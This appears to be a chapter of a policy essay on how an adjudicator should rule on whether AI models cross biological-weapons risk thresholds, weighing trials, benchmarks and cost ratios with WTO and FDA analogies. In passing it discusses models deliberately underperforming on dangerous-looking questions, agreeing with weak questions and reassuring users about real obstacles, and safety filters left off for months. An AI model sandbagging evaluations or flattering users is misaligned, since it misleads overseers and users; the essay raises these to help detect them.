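An adjudicator who finds that a null trial could have missed the danger still has to rule on the model, because if she declines, the developer can release it with whatever safeguards it chooses. In the virology dispute, she has to weigh high test scores against an inconclusive trial.

She can first check whether the trial rules out an effect as large as the threshold, and whether the benchmark has a record of predicting such effects. She can then use both findings to estimate how likely the danger is, and compare how much harm each possible mistake would do.

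### From the evidence to a probability

The adjudicator should consider the trial first because it can be enough to settle the matter. If the threshold were a fivefold rise in the share of novices who succeed, Hong and colleagues' result would rule out a rise that large for mid-2025 models, and the adjudicator could clear those models whatever their benchmark scores. If the threshold is a twofold rise, or the dispute is about a newer model, the trial does not settle the question.

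No benchmark of dangerous ability has a record of predicting uplift, so she can't convert a score into an expected effect. A high score may still make the danger more probable. By how much depends on the likelihood ratio, r, which is how many times more often dangerous models reach such a score than harmless ones do. If she starts from the 22% chance of a tripling that remained after the null trial in the earlier calculation, the new probability is

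P(danger) = (0.22 × r) ÷ (0.22 × r + 0.78)

| Likelihood ratio of the score | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 (harmless models score just as high) | 22% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 59% |

Nobody has the data to choose between these rows, but a low ratio seems right for a score that every leading model now reaches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists scores of 0.55 to 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test for three recent models, all far above the expert average. Passing is weak evidence of uplift if any strong new model would pass whether or not it helps novices in a laboratory.

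She also has to avoid counting the score twice. If she gave the danger an even chance before the trial because the model had scored so well, the 22% already reflects the score.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, C the cost of restricting a safe model, and L the cost of clearing a dangerous one. The expected cost of each ruling is the cost of its mistake multiplied by the chance of making it:

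restricting: (1 − p) × C

clearing: p × L

Restricting is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, that means she should restrict if

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the bar is 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so a probability of 22% is high enough to restrict the model. If L and C are equal, the bar is 50%, and 22% is low enough to clear it. Two adjudicators who agree on every fact can therefore rule in opposite ways if they weigh L and C differently.

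They may not need to agree on exact costs, though. For each probability there is a break-even ratio, (1 − p) ÷ p, above which restriction is the better choice:

| Probability of danger | Restrict if L is more than this many times C |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 14% | 6.1 |
| 22% | 3.5 |
| 36% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 |

At 22%, someone who thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm will restrict, and so will someone who thinks it is a thousand times as bad.

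L is the harm that restricting a dangerous model would actually prevent, minus C. Legitimate users lose some of the model's help even when it is dangerous, and safeguards rarely prevent all the harm. Suppose C is 1 unit and the restriction would prevent 21 units of harm. L is then 20 and the bar is 4.8%. If determined users could get around the safeguards half the time, the restriction would prevent only 10.5 units, and the bar would rise to 9.5%. Weak safeguards thus make a restriction harder to justify, and an adjudicator who doubts them should consider stronger ones or holding the model back.

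### Putting figures on the costs

Parry and colleagues' survey of forecasters provides a rough way to estimate L. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was half a percentage point higher when forecasters imagined a trial in which AI clearly helped novices. If such an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the extra risk would mean an expected loss of $5 billion.

If safeguards prevented all of that loss and cost legitimate users $250 million, restriction would be justified when the probability of danger exceeded 5%. If they cost $2.5 billion, the threshold would be 50%. At a 22% probability, the adjudicator should restrict if the safeguards cost less than $1.1 billion.

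These figures are only an illustration. The forecasters had badly misjudged how many novices would finish, and their forecasts cover the risk from all AI models together. If ten other models of similar ability are freely available, restricting one model prevents very little. A national regulator would therefore have a smaller L than a treaty body that could restrict all the models at once.

The burden of safeguards is hard to see from outside because it consists mostly of research that was delayed or never happened. One recent decision gives an idea of its size. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Apparently most of the blocks had stopped people the company did not mean to stop.

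### Who should set the costs

A developer bears most of C, in lost sales and annoyed customers, but would bear only a small part of L, since the victims of an outbreak could be anywhere. Left to itself, it will tend to set the ratio too low. A regulator will tend to set it too high, because the public would blame it for a disaster but would hardly notice a delayed vaccine.

Biologists and statisticians can estimate p, but they have no special authority on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. The FDA's expert panels and its Commissioner divide the work in a similar way. A treaty's member governments could set that ratio for each kind of danger before any particular model is in dispute. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, and the adjudicator couldn't choose a ratio to get the ruling she wanted. She should publish both her probability and the ratio, so that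 critics can see which one they disagree with.

Any ruling implies a ratio between the harm of a missed danger and the harm of a false alarm, even if people consider such numbers too speculative to write down. An adjudicator who clears a model with an estimated 22% chance of being dangerous has implicitly decided that a missed danger is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the governments affected may want to know that.

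### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the ratio of L to C has much the same effect. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which is the 50% bar the formula gives when both kinds of error are equally bad. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the same formula, that sets the bar for conviction at 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. When L is 20 times C, the developer loses unless the probability of danger is below 5%, so in practice the developer bears the burden of proof.

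The developer should bear the burden of proof because it has the model, the training records and the version without safeguards, and it profits from the release. If the regulator had to prove the danger, a company could protect itself by testing as little as possible.

The main argument against putting the burden of proof on the company is that it can't show that no one, anywhere, could use its model to do harm, and a rule that demanded this would block every model. So the rule has to set a standard that a company can meet. It might, for instance, require a trial whose confidence interval excludes a doubling of novices' success. If 6.6% of the comparison group succeed, as in the laboratory trial, and AI makes no difference, researchers would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as in that trial, for an 80% chance of excluding a doubling. For an outcome that 18% of the comparison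 group reach, they would need about 150 in each group.

The burden of proof can also shift during a case. The regulator would first have to give a reason for concern, and the developer would then have to answer it. Benchmarks suit the regulator's part because they cost little to run and cover every new model. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish preliminary screening signals from confirmed determinations of risk. A high score would require the developer to produce better evidence, but would not be a finding against the developer.

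### Four possible orders

| Order | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | The trial excludes the threshold effect, or the probability of danger is below the bar | No extra safeguards, unless new evidence reopens the case |
| Crossed | Strong evidence, ideally including a trial, shows that the model meets the threshold | Safeguards stay until the developer proves they are unnecessary |
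| Provisional ruling | The probability is above the bar, but the evidence is thin and a trial could improve it | Safeguards start now, and a confirmatory trial must report by a set date |
| No finding | The evidence is too poor to support any estimate | The developer must supply what is missing, under an interim rule |

When benchmark scores are high, the trial is null and the model has around a 22% probability of being above the threshold, a provisional ruling usually fits best. A ruling of "crossed" would probably be wrong, and it might bind later cases about similar models. A ruling of "not crossed" would let the developer release the model without extra safeguards, which is too risky if a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

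A provisional ruling can initially impose the same safeguards as a finding that the model crossed the threshold. But the provisional ruling expires on a set date unless the adjudicator renews it and gives reasons, whereas after a finding the developer has to reopen the case to have the safeguards lifted.

If an adjudicator orders "no finding", a model already on sale stays on sale. Anthropic recently reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored, on a test of running influence campaigns, in the range associated with the company's second level of harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it doesn't settle which safeguards should apply while someone builds a better test. If "no finding" leaves the developer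 free to carry on, the developer also gains by submitting weak evidence. The adjudicator should therefore state what applies in the meantime.

### A trial that can change the ruling

The confirmatory trial in a provisional ruling is worth running only if some result would change the decision. Suppose the probability is 22% and the bar is 4.8%. The usual 5% false-alarm rate and Bayes' rule give these results:

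| Power of the new trial | Probability after another null result | Probability after significant uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6% | 82% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 84% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 84% |

If a second trial has the conventional 80% power, another null result would still leave the probability above the bar, so the safeguards would stay whatever the trial found. The adjudicator should order a trial with at least 90% power, or say in advance that the ratio of costs is low enough for a smaller trial to change the ruling.

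A developer under a provisional ruling wants the trial to finish quickly and show no uplift, the reverse of what a drug company wants under accelerated approval. The easiest way to get that result is to run a small trial with unmotivated participants who barely use the model. The order should therefore fix the number and type of participants, their training, the main outcome and the model version. The developer can pay for the trial, but independent researchers should run it.

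The date also has to be realistic. A laboratory trial can take more than a year, so an order that named only one model would probably expire after that model was out of use. It would be better to extend the safeguards to any later model of similar or greater ability, and to have the researchers test the strongest one available when recruitment starts.

### The WTO rule on provisional measures

International trade law already has a rule of this kind. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on health measures, in force since 1995, a country normally needs a scientific risk assessment to block imports to protect people, animals or plants from disease and contamination. Article 5.7 lets the country act provisionally on the available information when "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", but it must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period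 of time".

The WTO's judges have enforced these duties. Before accepting a pest treatment, Japan required exporters to test it separately on each variety of a fruit. In 1999 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, ruled that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, partly because Japan had neither sought the missing evidence nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. In 2003, in a dispute over a disease of apple trees, the Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. Researchers had studied the disease for decades, so Japan could not justify a provisional measure by pointing to remaining doubts. In 2006 a WTO panel rejected national bans on genetically modified crops in six EU countries because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops.

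An adjudicator could use the same distinction. Because experts will always disagree about AI models, disagreement alone should not justify a provisional ruling. The virology dispute would probably still qualify for one, since researchers have run only one sizeable laboratory trial. Once several large trials exist, the case for provisional measures will be weaker, and the adjudicator will have to rule one way or the other.

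Article 5.7 is a less helpful model in two respects. It sets no date, so governments have argued about what a reasonable period is. Panels have also disagreed about the burden of proof. The panel in the apple case required Japan to show that it met the conditions, while the panel in the crops case required the complaining countries to show that the EU had not. A treaty on AI should settle both points in its text.

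The duty to seek evidence also needs some adjustment for AI. The WTO places it on the government that imposes the measure, because that government might be content to leave the measure in place. An AI regulator may likewise be content to wait, but the developer may be eager for a weak trial. The regulator should therefore be responsible for getting the trial done, and the developer should have to provide the model and the money.

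### How Anthropic ruled on known weapons

Developers have already made rulings like this about their own models. Anthropic's precautionary release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, described earlier, was in effect a provisional ruling with no date set for a trial.

Later models have had similar treatment. Anthropic's policy now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, and another for novel weapons, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. Before testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set the scores that it would consider notable:

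| Automated test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | all criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

Anthropic put little weight on the last test, and plans to drop it, because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and fail some that would. From the full set of results, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross CB-1, though this was hard to say with full confidence, and decided to treat the model as though it had. The safeguards include software that blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen, vetting of users who want exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model's weights. The company considers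 the remaining risk low but not negligible.

This decision is sensible under the cost rule. High scores and uncertainty about real ability likely put the probability above 5%, and the safeguards let Anthropic keep selling the model. But Anthropic does not publish a probability or a ratio of costs, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was or what evidence would reverse it.

### Whether provisional measures become permanent

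The most common objection to provisional measures is that they rarely end. The EU's restrictions on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones support this objection. After losing a WTO case in 1998, the EU passed a new law in 2003 that banned one hormone permanently and five others provisionally, while it sought better evidence. More than 20 years later, the provisional bans were still in place.

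The same could happen with the known-weapons safeguards. More than 15 months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic had not decided whether any of its models had crossed the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place, and that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Both choices save effort, but together they remove the occasions on which anyone would find out if the safeguards were unnecessary.

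With an expiry date, a measure ends unless the adjudicator renews it. If the adjudicator must publish reasons for every renewal, the measure can't continue simply because nobody has looked at it. The order should also name the result that would end it, for example a trial of a stated size whose confidence interval excludes a doubling. If the developer delays the trial, the period should be extended by the length of that delay so that the developer doesn't benefit from the expiry.

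Developers can also narrow safeguards without removing them. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by 85% but kept the most sensitive topics covered, and narrowing of this kind is probably more realistic than full removal. Anthropic made that change on its own, but under a treaty the adjudicator would need to approve such a change or at least be told about it.

Provisional safeguards can fail in the opposite way, by lapsing without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in August 2026 that its filters had been off for contractors' exchanges for 11 months. Contractors are a smaller and more accountable group than the public, so the gap may have done little harm. But it lasted almost as long as a provisional ruling might, and an adjudicator who relied on the company's description of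 its safeguards would not have known the filters were off. The order should require regular proof that the safeguards are running.

### Novel weapons: high scores and sceptical experts

Anthropic made the opposite ruling for novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic describes two automated tests for this threshold. It developed them with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, using unpublished data so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

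In one test, a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the results for others and designs new sequences that should score well. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 75th percentile at design and their 90th at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. In the other test, a model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Working from its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than a standard specialist program. So on both tests it passed marks that the company had called notable.

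The experts were less impressed. They rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it 4. The experts found that it produced few new ideas, went along with weak questions, reassured users about real obstacles until challenged, and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2.

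Another exercise suggests the opposite. Five PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an engineered plant disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If generalists with a model can nearly match specialists, the model is replacing some scarce expertise. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift, and people have misjudged how much AI helps them before.

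Anthropic has a reasonable basis for ranking expert opinion above the scores. It regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a person can design good RNA sequences without being able to lead a weapons programme. But expert ratings are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and Anthropic acknowledges a bias in them. The experts used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed, which occasionally refused requests or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that this version also showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final one, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

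It then added the wider restrictions on sensitive biology that it had applied to the previous model, Mythos 5, although its finding did not require them. Of the four orders, it issued "not crossed" but applied the safeguards of a provisional ruling. Calling the ruling provisional would have been more accurate. The site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement push such decisions towards "not crossed", and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. A provisional ruling would serve the same purpose.

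### Outside review and the next model

An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but it criticised how the company reached that conclusion. The ruling depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed chemical weapons. One of those three gave a rating of 0, so replacing a single rater could change the overall result.

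The reviewers also thought the RNA test might understate the model's ability. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommended showing how the model's score changes with a larger budget. If the score kept rising, the gap between the automated results and the experts' opinions would widen.

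Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic reported no independent assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had given outside testers access for other risks, such as automated AI research. They wanted a third party to see all the unpublished data behind the ruling. Government testers apparently had no role either. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as the first time the UK's AI Security Institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

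This matters more when the decisions are close. In June 2026 Anthropic called its ruling on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on earlier models, and wrote that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that by August the company had also updated its novel-weapons threshold. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a treaty adjudicator could not let one party change it while she was applying it.

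In November the company released a stronger model, again in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic again ruled that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the new system card, quotes results from another planning exercise. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams did with it in 16 hours, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders again found that the model was poor at judging what was new and which details mattered.

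The two measures suggest different conclusions, much as benchmarks and trials do. The estimated time saved nearly doubled, but the low feasibility scores suggest that even fast plans would probably fail. The time estimate is also only a grader's opinion, since nobody ran the comparison.

Mowshowitz agrees with the ruling but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If the company asks only whether each model is much better than the last, a series of small improvements could pass the threshold without any ruling recording it. An adjudicator can prevent this by setting the number before testing begins and comparing every new model with it.

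## When the trial finds uplift and the benchmarks are low

An adjudicator may also face the opposite conflict, in which a model scores reassuringly low on benchmarks but a trial shows that people do much better with it. She must then decide whether the scores are a good reason to doubt the trial. Drug regulators have faced this problem with treatments that helped patients without changing the expected marker.

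### Drugs that worked without moving the marker

Sipuleucel-T, sold as Provenge, treats prostate cancer that has spread and no longer responds to hormone treatment. Technicians collect immune cells from a patient's blood, expose them to a protein found in prostate tumours, and return them to him, three times over about a month. The manufacturer, Dendreon, first ran two small trials to see whether the treatment delayed the cancer's growth. Neither showed a significant delay. But in the larger trial, with 127 men, the risk of death was 41% lower on the drug, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

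In March 2007 an FDA panel voted 17 to 0 that Provenge was safe and 13 to 4 that it worked, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA's drug approval process is caught in crossfire*. The FDA still asked Dendreon for more evidence. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Provenge Panel's Uncertainty Was More Persuasive To FDA Than Its Vote* reports that the agency gave more weight to the doubts panel members voiced than to their votes. The application also lacked information about the factory, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the drug.

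*Sipuleucel-T Immunotherapy for Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer* (Kantoff, Higano and colleagues, 2010) reports a third trial, which randomised 512 men. The investigators first chose cancer growth and pain as the main outcomes. They switched to survival after seeing the earlier results, but before they knew which men in the new trial were on the drug.

| Outcome | Sipuleucel-T | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
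| Median survival | 25.8 months | 21.7 months |
| Alive after three years | 31.7% | 23.0% |
| Median time until the cancer grew | 14.6 weeks | 14.4 weeks |

The hazard ratio was 0.78 for death (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.98) and 0.95 for cancer growth (0.77 to 1.17). Kantoff and colleagues suggest that the immune response takes time to build, and half of the men had measurable growth within 15 weeks, perhaps before the drug could act. Other treatments for this disease had also lengthened survival without delaying growth, or delayed growth without lengthening survival.

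The FDA approved sipuleucel-T in 2010. European regulators found the decision harder, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2013). The agency's cancer advisers thought that when survival and tumour growth disagree, the evidence should be especially convincing and other measures should support it, but here the other measures did not. Its statisticians pointed out that the confidence interval came close to 1. They also worried that 57% of men in the sipuleucel-T group had later received the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, against 50% on placebo, and had received it sooner.

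The committee that made the ruling asked whether docetaxel could explain a difference of that size. Docetaxel adds about 2.4 months of life in such patients, and the share who received it was about 7 percentage points higher in the sipuleucel-T group. That accounts for roughly 0.07 × 2.4 = 0.17 months, or five days, of the 4.1-month gain. In the 127-man trial, the placebo group used docetaxel more and still died sooner.

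The committee also considered whether the placebo procedure had harmed older men by removing immune cells. It had removed at most about 1.5% of the body's lymphocytes, and these men did not have more infections. The committee accepted that the drug worked, mainly because the hazard ratios for death favoured it in all three trials (0.59, 0.79 and 0.78), although the second was not statistically significant.

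Interferon gamma is a clearer case. People with chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, get repeated, dangerous infections because their white blood cells can't make enough superoxide, a chemical that helps kill microbes. In preliminary studies, brief treatment with interferon gamma raised superoxide production, so superoxide was the obvious marker.

*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (Gallin, Malech and colleagues, 1991) randomised 128 patients with chronic granulomatous disease to the drug or a placebo for up to a year. Serious infections occurred in 14 of 63 patients on the drug and 30 of 65 on placebo, with 20 such infections in total on the drug and 56 on placebo. *How I Treat*, a 2026 review of the disease, reports that in further studies the drug did not increase the activity of the superoxide-producing enzyme in most patients. The FDA approved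 the drug on the infection results, although how it works is still not fully understood. A trial that measured only superoxide might have led researchers to abandon it.

### Why a dangerous model might score low

No published study appears to document a clear case of this conflict for a dangerous AI ability. Claude Opus 4 seemed to give people some uplift, but it doesn't qualify because its virology score was already well above the expert average. Developers have little reason to run trials on models with low scores, so nobody may have looked where such a case is most likely. At least four things could produce one, and an adjudicator can check for each.

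| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The model refused or held back | Count refusals separately from wrong answers, and retest a version without safeguards |
| Testers drew too little out of the model | Repeat the test with more time, tools and attempts, and see whether the score keeps rising |
| The benchmark tests the wrong skill | Ask specialists to inspect a sample of the answers that passed and failed |
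| The person and the model each supply what the other lacks | Test people alone, the model alone, and both together on the same tasks |

Refusals can lower a benchmark score. A model that could answer 60% of the questions but refuses half of them at random will score about 30% if the grader marks refusals as wrong, as automatic graders usually do. A person using the same model can rephrase the question or ask for part of the answer.

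Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in expert testing, uplift trials and the automated tests for known weapons. It therefore reported several scores from the earlier version, without safeguards, that its experts had used. Counting refusals won't reveal a model that deliberately gives wrong answers, but testers can look for this by adding harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the model does much worse only on questions that look dangerous, it may be deliberately underperforming.

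Weak elicitation is a more common and less suspicious explanation for low scores. In Anthropic's RNA test, models normally had two hours to use their tools. In a variant, Anthropic gave them 24 hours, twice as many tokens, and eight graded reports of an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the variant, so its ordinary score understated what it could do with more time and help.

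A small change to the testing software can change which models exceed a threshold. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to mean anything. But if a rule had set the threshold at 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

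### The DNA design test

Anthropic's DNA design test may measure the wrong skill. In the test, a model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus without alerting the companies that screen DNA orders. An automatic grader checks each design against five criteria. To reach Anthropic's lower level of concern, a model's designs must meet all five criteria for all ten viruses using at least one method. Mythos 5.1's designs did so for one virus.

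The score is poor evidence that the model is safe. All the models tested got full marks on the two criteria for whether a company could make the fragments and whether they would pass screening. They differed on the three criteria for whether the fragments would assemble and work. The grader is unreliable on that question, which is why Anthropic plans to retire the test.

The bar is also very high. Suppose a model had one attempt at each virus and met each criterion 90% of the time, independently. It would meet all five criteria for a given virus 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but for all ten viruses only about 0.5% of the time (0.59¹⁰). A model could therefore get most of the designs right and still almost never pass, although an attacker needs only one design that works. An adjudicator should look at the separate results as well as whether the model passed.

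This example shows how a low score can mislead, but nobody has published a trial of what people can do on the same task with Mythos 5.1, so it is not a documented conflict between a benchmark and a trial.

### When people and models complement each other

A benchmark can accurately measure what a model does alone without measuring what a person can do with its help. Suppose a task requires someone to notice a fault in an experiment and then work out how to fix it. A person notices the fault 80% of the time but knows the fix only 10% of the time. The model, which has to rely on photographs, notices the fault 10% of the time but knows the fix 80% of the time. If the two steps are independent, each succeeds alone 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1). Together they could succeed 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), if the person describes the fault well and follows the model's advice. The model's benchmark score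 would be 8%, and the trial would show an eightfold uplift.

The nearest published example is Anthropic's crop-protection exercise, described earlier, in which teams had to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus that resisted an existing type of treatment. Generalists using the model nearly matched specialists, and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that they had largely closed the gap in expertise. One generalist team received the highest score for innovation, which is surprising because experts elsewhere in the same evaluation complained that the model rarely had new ideas.

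The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed problems that the model missed. For example, they saw that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways, so combining them involved a trade-off. The model's mistakes were more likely to go uncorrected when the user didn't know how to challenge it. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

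The exercise is too small to prove that generalists can match specialists. It found no clear difference between them, but with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, it had almost no power to detect one. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs of top teams. Every team had the model, so the exercise isn't evidence of uplift, though it is a reason to run an uplift trial.

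### How a positive trial can mislead

An adjudicator should examine a surprising positive trial as carefully as a null one. If a model is useless, a test at the 5% level will still show a significant difference one time in 20. With ten independent trials, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

About half of these false positives would suggest that the model makes people perform worse, so the chance of at least one false sign of uplift in ten trials is about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The same problem arises when researchers measure ten outcomes in one trial, although the risk is usually somewhat lower because results from the same people tend to be correlated. At the stricter 0.5% level that some guidelines recommend, the chance of any false positive in ten trials falls to about 5%.

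Now consider a trial with 100 people in each group, in which 10 succeed with the internet alone and 25 succeed with the model. The gain is 15 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) = 0.15 ± 0.10

The gain is between about 5 and 25 percentage points. The P value is about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation if this was the only trial and the only main outcome. The ratio of the two success rates is 2.5, with an interval from about 1.3 to 4.9. If the threshold is a twofold gain, the trial is good evidence of uplift but does not prove that the model crossed the threshold.

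Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model, at least 20 of 100 must succeed with it for the difference to be significant. If the true gain is five percentage points, any significant gain over that comparison group will be at least twice the true one. An adjudicator should therefore expect a second trial to show a smaller effect, as happened with Avastin.

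People in the internet group know they don't have the model, and may be disappointed and give up. In the example, suppose five of them gave up who would otherwise have succeeded. Had they kept trying, the comparison would have been 15 against 25, which is not statistically significant. The adjudicator should ask how many people dropped out of each group, how long they worked, and whether the graders knew who had used the model. But if some people in the internet group secretly used AI, the trial probably understated the uplift.

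Researchers also make many choices that readers can't see, such as how to set up the model and which participants to exclude. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research in which only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences held up with new data. In fields that require researchers to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contained significant coding errors. An adjudicator should have an independent analyst rerun the analysis before relying on it.

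Selective publication could distort the record in either direction. Academics may find it easier to publish a positive result, while a developer may avoid publishing one that would require costly safeguards. A public register of trials, with the main outcome measure recorded before each begins, would address both problems. Without one, the adjudicator can require the developer to list every trial it has started, including those it stopped early.

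### Why a sound trial should usually prevail

Low scores should affect the adjudicator's estimate of the danger before she sees the trial. Suppose they lead her to put the chance of substantial uplift at only 5%. A trial of 200 people has about 80% power to detect a rise from 10% to 25%. Counting the full 5% false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(effect | positive trial) = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.46

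The table compares this with a case in which someone ran ten such trials and published only a positive one.

| Probability before the trial | After one registered positive trial | After a positive trial selected from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 46% | 12% |
| 10% | 64% | 22% |

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she should restrict the model when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 5%. A single registered trial that finds uplift is enough to pass that threshold, even for someone who began at 1%. Selective publication makes the evidence much weaker, but it changes the decision only for someone who began with a very low estimate.

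A positive trial also needs less interpretation than a low benchmark score. It shows that having the model helped some people do the task better. A low score shows that the model failed a particular test under particular conditions, which is reassuring only if the adjudicator can rule out refusals, weak elicitation, a poor test, and the possibility that users could make up for what the model lacks.

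The low scores deserve more weight if the researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the results, or can't account for other trials. They also deserve more weight if a larger trial of the same model with similar users found no effect, as PROLONG did for Makena, or if the trial left out a necessary step that a well-tested benchmark covers. For example, a trial may show that people write better plans with a model, while the model does badly on a realistic test of a laboratory step that those people can't do without help. In that case, the low score is evidence that their plans would fail.

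An objection thought of after the trial should meet the standard that the EMA's committee applied to docetaxel. The developer should have to show that the suspected flaw could account for most of the effect. Pointing out the flaw should not be enough, because every trial has flaws.

If the trial is sound and the effect clearly exceeds the threshold, the adjudicator should rule that the model has crossed it. If she has serious doubts about the trial, it is better to rule provisionally and run a second one. The FDA asked for another trial of sipuleucel-T and kept the drug off the market for three years, until it had reviewed the results. A suspect AI model would by default stay in use during the second trial, so an adjudicator who wanted to be as cautious would have to apply the safeguards first.
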